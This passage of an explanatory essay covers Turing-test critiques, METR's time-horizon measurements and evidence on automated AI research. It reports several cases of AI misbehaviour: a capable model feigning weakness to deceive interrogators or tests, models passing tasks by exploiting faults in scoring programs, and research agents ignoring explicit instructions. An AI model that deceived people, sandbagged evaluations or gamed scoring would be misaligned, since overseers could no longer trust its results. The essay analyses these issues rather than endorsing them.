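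French's claim that the test rewards likeness to people has held up better than his claim that a machine would need a human life to pass. In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, Turney (2001) tried to answer French's questions by counting how often words appeared near one another on about 350 million web pages. On a scale of 1 to 10, his method rated "Flugly" 1 for an actress, 2 for an accountant in a comic film and 10 for a teddy bear, the same order as French's. The evidence was thin, since the first two ratings rested on one page and four pages respectively. Turney's search also accepted other words beginning with "Flu", so pages about teddy bears called Fluffy may explain much of the teddy bear rating. A rejoinder, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, reported that the method failed even on simple questions of this kind,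 and argued that a clever interrogator would expose the machine even if it could answer many of them.

Language models learn much more from text than Turney's program could, but they still differ from people. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) found that models could learn much about emotion from language alone, but their knowledge of sensation and movement remained poor. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) took two psychology experiments in which people list the properties of concepts and repeated them with 21 language models. The models differed from people, by a large and consistent margin, in what they connected with abstract concepts.

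An interrogator who had collected human averages beforehand might exploit that difference. Jones and Bergen's interrogators had no such averages, and their questions about human experiences were among the least useful. French predicted that a machine without a human life would always fail. His prediction was therefore wrong for ordinary judges, but remains untested for judges prepared as he described.

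Publishing a good question can also spoil it. In *Dusting Off the Turing Test*, French told readers to put their palms together with the middle fingers folded down, then try to part each remaining pair of fingers. The ring fingers will not part. French doubted that a computer without a body could answer a question about this, but once people have described the trick in print, a language model can learn the answer from the text.

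### Tests without a human ceiling

Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), urged AI researchers to give up the Turing test as a goal. They expected that a system built from AI's successful techniques would be "far too good and far too bad" to pass. Its makers could hide its inhuman talents, but Hayes and Ford compared that to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. A winning program in the Loebner competition had done something similar by mistyping words and correcting them at human speed. Some Loebner judges also mistook a woman for a machine because she wrote long, informative and well-composed paragraphs.

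Hayes and Ford also claimed that a truly human-like program would be nearly useless, since there are already plenty of people and the best software does what people cannot. This goes too far, because a program that can stand in for a person in conversation has obvious commercial and criminal uses. Their claim is more convincing for engineering and science, where a calculator that made human mistakes would be less useful than an ordinary one.

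If likeness to humans is the wrong scale, researchers need another. In 2000 the Spanish computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo called for tests that would give degrees instead of a pass or fail, measure several abilities separately and not use humans as the reference. Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, later compared what happens to different measures once a machine reaches human level:

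- The Turing test has a ceiling, because nothing can be more human than a human.
- A video game score can keep rising, but the points are arbitrary. One program reached 999,990 points in *Pac-Man*, against a best human performance of about 266,330, and nobody can say what it means to be almost four times as good.
- Researchers can extend some tasks beyond human ability by making them harder, for example by blurring the pictures that a system must recognize.
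- Some tasks have answers that do not depend on human opinion at all. A prediction that a patient will develop brain cancer within five years turns out right or wrong whatever the doctors thought.

Hernández-Orallo conceded that researchers had hardly adopted the alternative intelligence tests that he and others proposed. Comparisons with people are easier to understand, and human readers still have to judge the results of many language tasks, such as translation.

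### Small tells and large effects

Sempere (2023), in *There will always be a Voigt-Kampff test*, argued that some way of telling AI systems from people would probably persist as the systems improved, though he called this only plausible, despite the "always" in his title. The title refers to the test that exposes androids in the film *Blade Runner*. *Detecting Androids*, an article in the magazine *Philosophy Now*, makes the stronger philosophical claim that people will always be able to detect an android of human design, even if engineers solve every mechanical problem.

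Sempere listed features that might give a language model away, including bland speech, favourite phrases, ignorance of recent news and a poor grasp of things people rarely discuss, such as shame. Developers and users can remove some of these, as Jones and Bergen did with their persona prompt. However, a commercial detector could still recognize the model's wording, which supports Sempere's view that other clues will remain.

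He mainly argued that such clues have little to do with economic effects. The image generator DALL-E 2 had trouble drawing teeth, yet he liked a picture he had made with it so much that he used it on his social media profiles. He wrote the essay after forecasting AGI under a definition much like Samotsvety's adversarial test. A system with a few odd habits might fail that test for years while transforming the economy.

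Superhuman ability becomes a stronger clue that the speaker is a machine as models improve. Most of the clues on Sempere's list are weaknesses, so a defender of the test could hope that better models would no longer show them.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics comes close to the kind of measure Hernández-Orallo wanted, because a theorem is true or false whoever proves it, and checking a proof is usually easier than finding one. Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath problem set, consists of research-level mathematics problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that had defeated every AI system. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish the best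 systems.

The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the first comes from the original 50 problems and the second from a corrected set of 43. Epoch AI published the corrected set in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But the corrections can hardly explain a rise from one problem in twenty to nearly all of them. FrontierMath also has a maximum score, but its makers can raise it by writing harder problems. An imitation test keeps its ceiling however hard the questions are, because the machine only has to match its human foil.

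On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians in history, published about 1,500 papers over roughly sixty years. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that OpenAI's manuscripts include a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is important for studying prime numbers, and a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry.

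The manuscripts cannot all be counted as established theorems. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. This check makes a faulty argument very unlikely, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim and decide whether the result is new or important. OpenAI acknowledged that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, and these still needed expert review at the time of publication.

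No human mathematician has this combination of speed and range, and a conversation test does not reward it. Suppose an interrogator pastes in a Tier 4 problem and the human witness replies, "No idea, sorry." If GPT-6 Astra solves the problem, it reveals that it is the machine. It can avoid this by also claiming to have no idea, but a much weaker model that couldn't solve the problem could give the same reply, so the exchange would not show which model is more capable.

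### Can a model surpass the people it learned from?

The test limits how capable a machine can appear, and this is sometimes confused with a limit on how capable the machine can be. Language models begin by learning to predict text that people wrote. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that predicting text is harder than writing it, which suggests that this training need not limit models to the writers' abilities.

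Someone can easily multiply two large primes and write the product, followed by the primes themselves. To predict those primes, a model that has read only the product must factor it, which can be far beyond any human. A scientist writing up an experiment copies the result from a notebook, but a model predicting the paper has to work out what the experiment would have shown. Training therefore keeps rewarding a model for abilities that the writers did not have.

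This refutes the argument that the training task stops at human level, but it does not show that any model will acquire the extra abilities. Yudkowsky himself did not expect a language model to factor very large numbers, and learning common phrases may be a much easier way for a model to improve its predictions.

Chess offers a more direct test, because ratings measure players and programs on the same scale. In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next move in text records of online games between players below a certain rating. Models trained on games by players rated at most 1000, or at most 1300, reached ratings of about 1500. By the usual formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score about 95% of the available game points.

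The improvement came from a setting called temperature, which controls how a model chooses among possible moves. If the model gives move i a probability pᵢ, then at temperature T it plays that move with probability

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At a temperature of 1, the model chooses each move as often as it predicts the players would. Lower temperatures favour the most likely move. If 40% of weak players find the best move in a position and the rest divide equally among six bad ones, a model that has learned these frequencies finds the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, 73% of the time at 0.5, and almost always close to zero. The players' mistakes cancel out because they are scattered, much as a crowd's average guess can be better than most individual guesses.

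The method cannot correct a mistake that most players share. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to too little diversity in its data. The experiment shows that a model can surpass the people it imitates, but 1500 is far below a grandmaster's rating, so the result does not explain how a model could do research mathematics. Reinforcement learning is a more likely explanation, since it can reward a correct proof that no person has written.

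The chess models also show the conflict between skill and imitation within a single system. At a temperature of 1, a model reproduces the players' habits, including their blunders. When the temperature is near zero, it plays better than any of the players but resembles them less.

### Pretending to be weaker

A very capable machine could still follow Turing's advice and hide its strengths. To do this well, it must know what an ordinary person would know, how long they would take to answer and which mistakes they would make. Hernández-Orallo regards modelling other minds in this way as an important part of social intelligence, so a superhuman system that passed would show a real skill.

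But the result would then depend on the machine's willingness to deceive as well as its abilities. A developer could train two copies of the same model, one to follow any instruction to pose as a person and the other to admit that it is an AI whenever somebody asks. The second would fail as soon as the interrogator asked directly, as some of Jones and Bergen's interrogators did. The copies would be equally good at mathematics and differ only in honesty. Hayes and Ford complained that the test called for an "artificial con artist" instead of an artificial intelligence.

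Markus Pantsar, a philosopher at RWTH Aachen University, asks why intelligence should have anything to do with the ability to deceive. In his alternative test, an AI joins a human community and passes if, after enough interaction, the members cannot identify it as a computer. This replaces the interrogation with ordinary contact, but a superhuman AI would still have to hide what it could do, because a member who solved research problems in seconds would soon attract suspicion.

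A machine that can feign weakness in conversation could also do so on a test, so a low score shows a lack of ability only if the machine was trying. A high score on checkable mathematics problems, however, is hard to get without the ability, provided the answers have not leaked.

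## How long a task can a model finish alone? METR's time horizons

Much paid work consists of hours or days of decisions that nobody checks one by one, unlike a mathematics problem, which states exactly what to find and is complete once it is answered correctly. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures how much of such work AI models can do alone. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, most of METR's money comes from private philanthropies, though the major AI companies give it free computing credits in exchange for help testing their models.

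METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. As *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out, this is not the time an agent can work unattended. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only ten minutes for a task that takes a person two hours, and METR does not count the model's own time.

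### From timed people to a fitted curve

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the current version of the measurement, Time Horizon 1.1. It has five steps:

1. METR assembles a suite of tasks, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. The current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software, such as writing a function or training a classifier. The shortest take people a few seconds and the longest more than a day.
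2. Software engineers attempt the tasks against the clock, typically about four times per task. METR discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. For 29% of the tasks it has no valid timings and uses an expert's figure instead.
3. Each model attempts the same tasks several times without help, and the program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
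4. METR fits a curve to each model's results.
5. It reads the horizon off the curve at the chosen success rate.

The curve has the formula

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task and p is the model's chance of completing it, so p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. A higher α means a more capable model, and β is how much the logarithm of the odds falls each time the task doubles in length. METR uses the logarithm of t because the tasks range from seconds to many hours. It also gives less weight to large families of similar tasks so they do not dominate the result.

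At a 50% success rate, the odds are one to one and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power α/β. At 80%, the odds are four to one, so the 80% horizon is shorter by (ln 4)/β doublings.

### A worked example with Claude Opus 4.5

METR measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on its original suite in late 2025. The 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and the 80% horizon was 27 minutes. The first is 10.7 times the second, or 3.42 doublings, so

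β = ln 4 / 3.42 = 1.386 / 3.42 ≈ 0.405

Each doubling in task length multiplies the odds of success by e^(−0.405), or about two thirds. An eight-hour task is 0.73 doublings longer than the 50% horizon, which gives a 43% chance of success. A forty-hour task is 3.05 doublings longer, which gives 22%.

A 22% chance of finishing a week's work seems high for a model that fails half the time on five-hour tasks, and the estimate depends on the shape of the curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler model, in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of the time a human would need for the task. Its success rate would then halve with every additional 4 hours 49 minutes of task length.

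| Length of task | Success on METR's curve | Success with a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 32% |
| 40 hours | 22% | 0.3% |

If Opus 4.5 had a constant failure rate, its 80% horizon would be 93 minutes. METR's estimate is 27 minutes, so the assumption fits poorly on short tasks. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for a model. The 22% success rate at forty hours may mean that the model could nearly always complete about a fifth of those tasks and hardly ever the rest, rather than having a one-in-five chance at each. But METR had too few tasks of that length to check, and even the 50% horizon was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

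### From four minutes to at least sixteen hours

In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to the larger 1.1 suite and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The table below gives 50% horizons on that suite. The values for o1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from journalist Timothy Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
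| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

Nguyen and Fithian analysed a METR chart that ends with Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026. They stress that the horizons are calculated without release dates, so the exponential growth is a finding and not an assumption of the method.

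How fast the horizon doubles depends on which years and which suite an analyst chooses.

| Period | Suite | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Original | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Since 2019 | 1.1 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 1.1 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 1.1 | 89 days | 17 times |

Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) gave doubling times of about 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024, which suggests a more moderate acceleration than the 89-day figure. Some of the difference comes from the change of task suite. The recalculation lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so the ratio of GPT-5's horizon to GPT-4's became 2.4 to 3.6 times as large, although neither model had changed. METR notes that the new estimates mostly fall within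 the old confidence intervals, which shows how wide those were.

Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of doubling time. A time horizon of 16 hours must double about 3.4 times to reach a working month of 167 hours. That would take ten months if each doubling took 89 days, but almost two years if each took seven months. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues used the slower rate to project that AI could automate many month-long human software tasks within five years, if their results carried over to real software work.

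### Too few tasks that the best models fail

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it cannot. The suite had only 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Lee reports that the confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The top of that interval is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, a gap that would take eleven months to cover even at the fastest rate in the table. One therefore cannot tell from this model alone whether progress had sped up.

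METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks, and *The Customer Is the Builder* excludes those values when fitting its trends. In a progress report covering early 2026, METR (2026) described even the expanded task suite as nearly saturated.

Because so few tasks are informative, an analyst's small decisions can change the result. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported correcting a mistake in regularization, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following noise too closely. The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier models less, which slightly slowed the apparent trend.

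Models can also cheat, sometimes getting a passing score without doing the work, for instance by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. METR removed or rewrote some tasks that made this easy. Counting a dishonest pass as a success may credit the model with an ability it lacks, but counting it as a failure may underrate the model, which might have completed the task honestly without the shortcut. The choice can change the horizon substantially when only a few long tasks determine it.

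In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

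### Turing-test results beside time horizons

Few models have both a Turing-test result and a published horizon. The table has no horizon for GPT-4.5, but the horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month, gives a rough idea of what leading models could do then.

| Model | Result in a short Turing test | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Judged human 54% of the time in a two-party test, against 67% for real people | about 4 minutes |
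| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | Chosen over the real person in 73% of five-minute games | not in the series above (Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 1 hour) |
| GPT-5, persona prompt | Chosen over the real person in 59% of 15-minute games | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| GPT-5.2, prompt it wrote itself | In Finnish, 17 verdicts right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided | about 6 hours |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the horizon grew about ninetyfold, while judges' verdicts stayed fairly close to an even split. But three complete rows are too few for a meaningful correlation, and the tests also differed in format, language, length and prompt. Even a strong correlation across more models would be weak evidence of a link, because almost any two abilities that improved between 2023 and 2026 would be correlated.

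GPT-4 came fairly close to passing in a short conversation when it could complete only about half of four-minute software tasks. Doing well in such a conversation therefore does not require the ability to work alone for hours. The table contains no model with a long horizon that failed despite a good persona prompt, so it cannot show whether long horizons make a model better at passing.

An experiment could answer that question by giving ten models, with time horizons from one minute to one day, the same persona prompt and the same pool of interrogators. The conversations would probably need to be longer and harder than those in existing tests, because a model that already wins half its games has little room to show improvement.

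### Why working alone is a separate ability

In a conversation, the interrogator leads and the witness answers one message at a time. A witness that gets a detail wrong can make a joke or change the subject, but in a long task an early mistake affects everything built on it. One of METR's tasks is to write code that matches incoming payments across currencies and time zones without processing any of them twice. The instructions are 3,000 words long, and METR recorded a human time of 23 hours 37 minutes. A model that misreads a time zone rule in the first hour may write a lot of clean code that matches the wrong payments.

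Suppose a task has 100 steps, and a model gets each one right 99% of the time. If any uncorrected mistake ruins the task, the model has a 37% chance of completing it (0.99¹⁰⁰). That chance rises to 61% if the model notices and repairs half its mistakes, and to 90% if it repairs nine in ten. Its first attempt at each step is no more accurate than before, so an interrogator who saw only single replies would notice no difference. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use.

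The model also has to choose each next step, recognize when its plan has failed and decide when the work is finished, all without further prompting. METR's suite tests this only in part, because its instructions specify the goal, while an employee often has to find out what the goal is.

### Half the time, and only in software

Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that reliability is the main problem with these systems. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter, at about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. On the curve calculated above, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would fall to just under two minutes at 95% and about seven seconds at 99%. Those two numbers are unreliable, since one faulty scoring program among a hundred short tasks could make 99% unattainable, but they show that a 50% horizon reveals little about which tasks a model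 can do reliably.

The 50% figure is still useful for tracking progress. Witkin, one of the measure's harshest critics, agrees in *Against the METR graph* that the 80% horizons have grown at a similar rate. The practical value of a 50% success rate depends on how easily someone can check the result. If automatic tests reveal every failure, the user can run the model again, but if an expert needs a day to find the fault, a model that fails half the time may save no work.

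Marcus also objects that the chart covers only software. It does not show that a model can do most of what people do in 16 hours, or even watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly. The restriction was partly deliberate, because METR intended the suite to represent work useful for assisting AI research. The restriction makes the horizon more relevant to automated research than to AGI in general.

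### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

In 2025, Marcus and Ernest Davis had criticized the use of human completion time as the unit of measurement. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praised METR's care in building the tasks but called the premise flawed, because the time people need is a poor guide to how difficult a task is for a machine. A language model may fail at a simple problem about how objects move that a person solves in seconds, and a computer can do in a moment calculations that would take a person years.

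Nguyen and Fithian tested this objection on METR's data from 26 models. They replaced the straight-line relation between log time and difficulty with a flexible curve, which predicted the results of held-out attempts better than a standard fit did. Longer tasks were generally harder for AI, as METR assumes, but difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the gap between GPT-4 and o1 lies within that flat stretch, so those two years of progress may look larger on METR's chart than they were.

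Witkin also says the human timings come from a very small and biased sample. Ramez Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and that experts in a particular field could be as much as ten times faster. A four-hour METR task might then take the person who would normally do it less than half an hour.

### Tidy tasks and work that needs judgement

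Witkin acknowledges that Kwa and colleagues themselves listed ways in which their tasks differ from real work. A program can score every task, which leaves less room for open-ended problems and value judgements. No task involves cooperating or competing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few have severe consequences for a single mistake.

Evidence from workplaces suggests that models perform worse there than on the benchmark, though their workplace performance is also improving. Naam calculates that models reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He estimates that the benchmark horizon is 33 to 41 times as long as the workplace ones, but that benchmark horizon is an extrapolation from other test scores, which METR did not measure directly.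 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success on its own research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

METR's November 2026 update partly answers this criticism by including tasks that require judgement. One task was to design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on such tasks will remain difficult to establish. The curve requires a clear success or failure for every attempt, and experts may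 disagree about whether an evaluation is good.

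## Can AI do AI research?

Many forecasters treat automated AI research as the milestone that matters most, because a system that mastered AI research, unlike one that mastered tax law, might make the next AI system arrive sooner. According to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a 2025 pilot study, some economic models predict that automated AI research could compress many years of progress into months. METR (2026) studies the possibility to learn how capable, and so how dangerous, future systems will be. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that if systems could build their own successors, it would become much more important to secure and monitor them and to shape their behaviour.

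### The feedback argument

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. People now call this recursive self-improvement, though they disagree about whether the term requires full automation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the dispute by asking when acceleration would be self-sustaining, meaning that AI systems would be enough to speed up progress even if the number of researchers, the computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing. Good's conclusion does not follow automatically, because even if machines did all the research, progress could slow down as new ideas became harder to find or some other input ran short.

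In their basic model, A is algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when developers need less computation to train an AI model of a given ability. By one measure, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. C is the capabilities of AI models, and Ȧ is the rate at which A improves. Better algorithms make AI models more capable, and more capable models help researchers find further improvements. Regardless of who is looking, each discovery also makes the next one easier or harder to find.

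Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of each link by its elasticity, written ε, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The first term is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, and the product is the effect that runs through more capable models. If algorithmic efficiency rises by 10% and the total is 1.2, improvements come about 12% faster, so the percentage growth rate rises. If the total is 0.8, they come only about 8% faster, so the growth rate falls. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct effect is well below one, and steady progress has required ever more research effort. AI could be an exception only if the effect through more capable models brings the total to at least one.

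### How much must each improvement help?

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the loop's strength using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They assumed that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, and that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. Acceleration would then be self-sustaining if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency would improve models enough to roughly double the research effort.

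Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point actually raises productivity by 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Sixteen successive gains of 9% multiply productivity by four, whereas gains of 15% would multiply it by more than nine. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gains, but also expect each point to add more as models improve.

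The result is sensitive to the inputs. One estimate they list puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing only that figure lowers the threshold to about 7%, so the condition is met. If the engineers had really become only twice as productive, the return would be about 4%, and the condition would fail even with the lower threshold.

The loop could also weaken as it runs. Research needs experiments, which used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, by one estimate. If AI agents proposed ten times as many experiments and the company had chips for only twice as many, most proposals would have to wait. Some improvements are also limited, since code that already runs at half its maximum speed can at most double in speed. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick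 apples. Agents have so far mostly picked the low-hanging apples, which are the easy improvements. The Decoder describes a METR experiment in which six models tried to speed up a training program that people had already optimised heavily. Each model could spend up to $10,000, and their contributions were small.

Finally, the loop needs only the capabilities that improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration in the near term is more likely to be confined to work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, than to extend to the whole economy.

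### Reports from inside the companies

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, complains in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. OpenAI and Anthropic published much more evidence in September 2026, but each chose its own measure.

OpenAI announced that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. But people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to determine success and excluded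 tasks whose outcome was uncertain. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, and people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher, rather than an intern, by March 2028.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index grades tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and that over 90% was at AL3 or above. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system at AL5 would have to find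 a problem, decide what to do about it, then develop, test and deploy the solution by itself.

Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and acknowledged that its own models made the ratings, so the index lacks an independent check. It also measures how Anthropic divides up the work, not how fast the work goes. In a later Anthropic study, agents that employees direct spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. More agents will not speed up the work much if people's attention is already the limit.

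### Has the pace doubled?

Anthropic reported that its progress had sped up, but did not claim that the speed had doubled. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document published with the model, and at 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5.

METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.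 METR's estimate is higher than Anthropic's partly because it includes models Anthropic has not released.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the current acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI. If the pace had doubled, for example, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. Most of the help came from models working as assistants, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Earlier in 2026, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research would speed up substantially before full automation.

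The doubling is far from certain. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement in other work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. Outsiders cannot easily resolve these doubts because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

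Employees' own estimates are much higher. Those who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Writing code 12 times as fast may not speed up research by the same factor, because an experiment can still take all night to run.

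Cunningham and colleagues' condition is that progress would still speed up without growth in computing power. Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout, so even a real doubling would not show whether the company meets that condition. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the assessment and has little confidence in that conclusion.

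### Two papers, six days and two rejections

Most tests of automated AI research give agents a number to improve, such as the time it takes to train a small model, and agents often do well on them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment by Wen and colleagues in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Agents working in parallel looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The agents outperformed the human baseline, though the comparison was limited in scope. But a program could score every attempt, so the agents did not have to decide what would count as progress.

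Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test that kind of decision. They found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made them public, so an agent could not look up the answers. They gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing power for experiments and full web access. The original researchers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

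The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but both papers failed. The authors gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They gave the first paper 3 out of 4 for originality, but found that the evidence did not support the papers' conclusions and the writing was hard to follow.

The logs show that the agents proposed directions much like those the authors had taken, then rejected them after trials on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They stopped after spending less than half of the model budget, although their papers did not meet their own standard. They also ignored explicit instructions, including a limit on paper length.

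Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to send their drafts to AI reviewers. Over dozens of rounds, the reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the faults that the researchers later found. The agents needed to redesign the experiment, but they mostly responded by adding caveats to the text.

The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Two papers are also a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software to check whether the software around the model had caused the mistakes, and it made nearly all the same ones. More capable models have come out since, so these mid-2026 results may already be out of date. The method is still a useful marker to follow because it can be repeated on new unpublished papers.

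### Peer review as an imitation game

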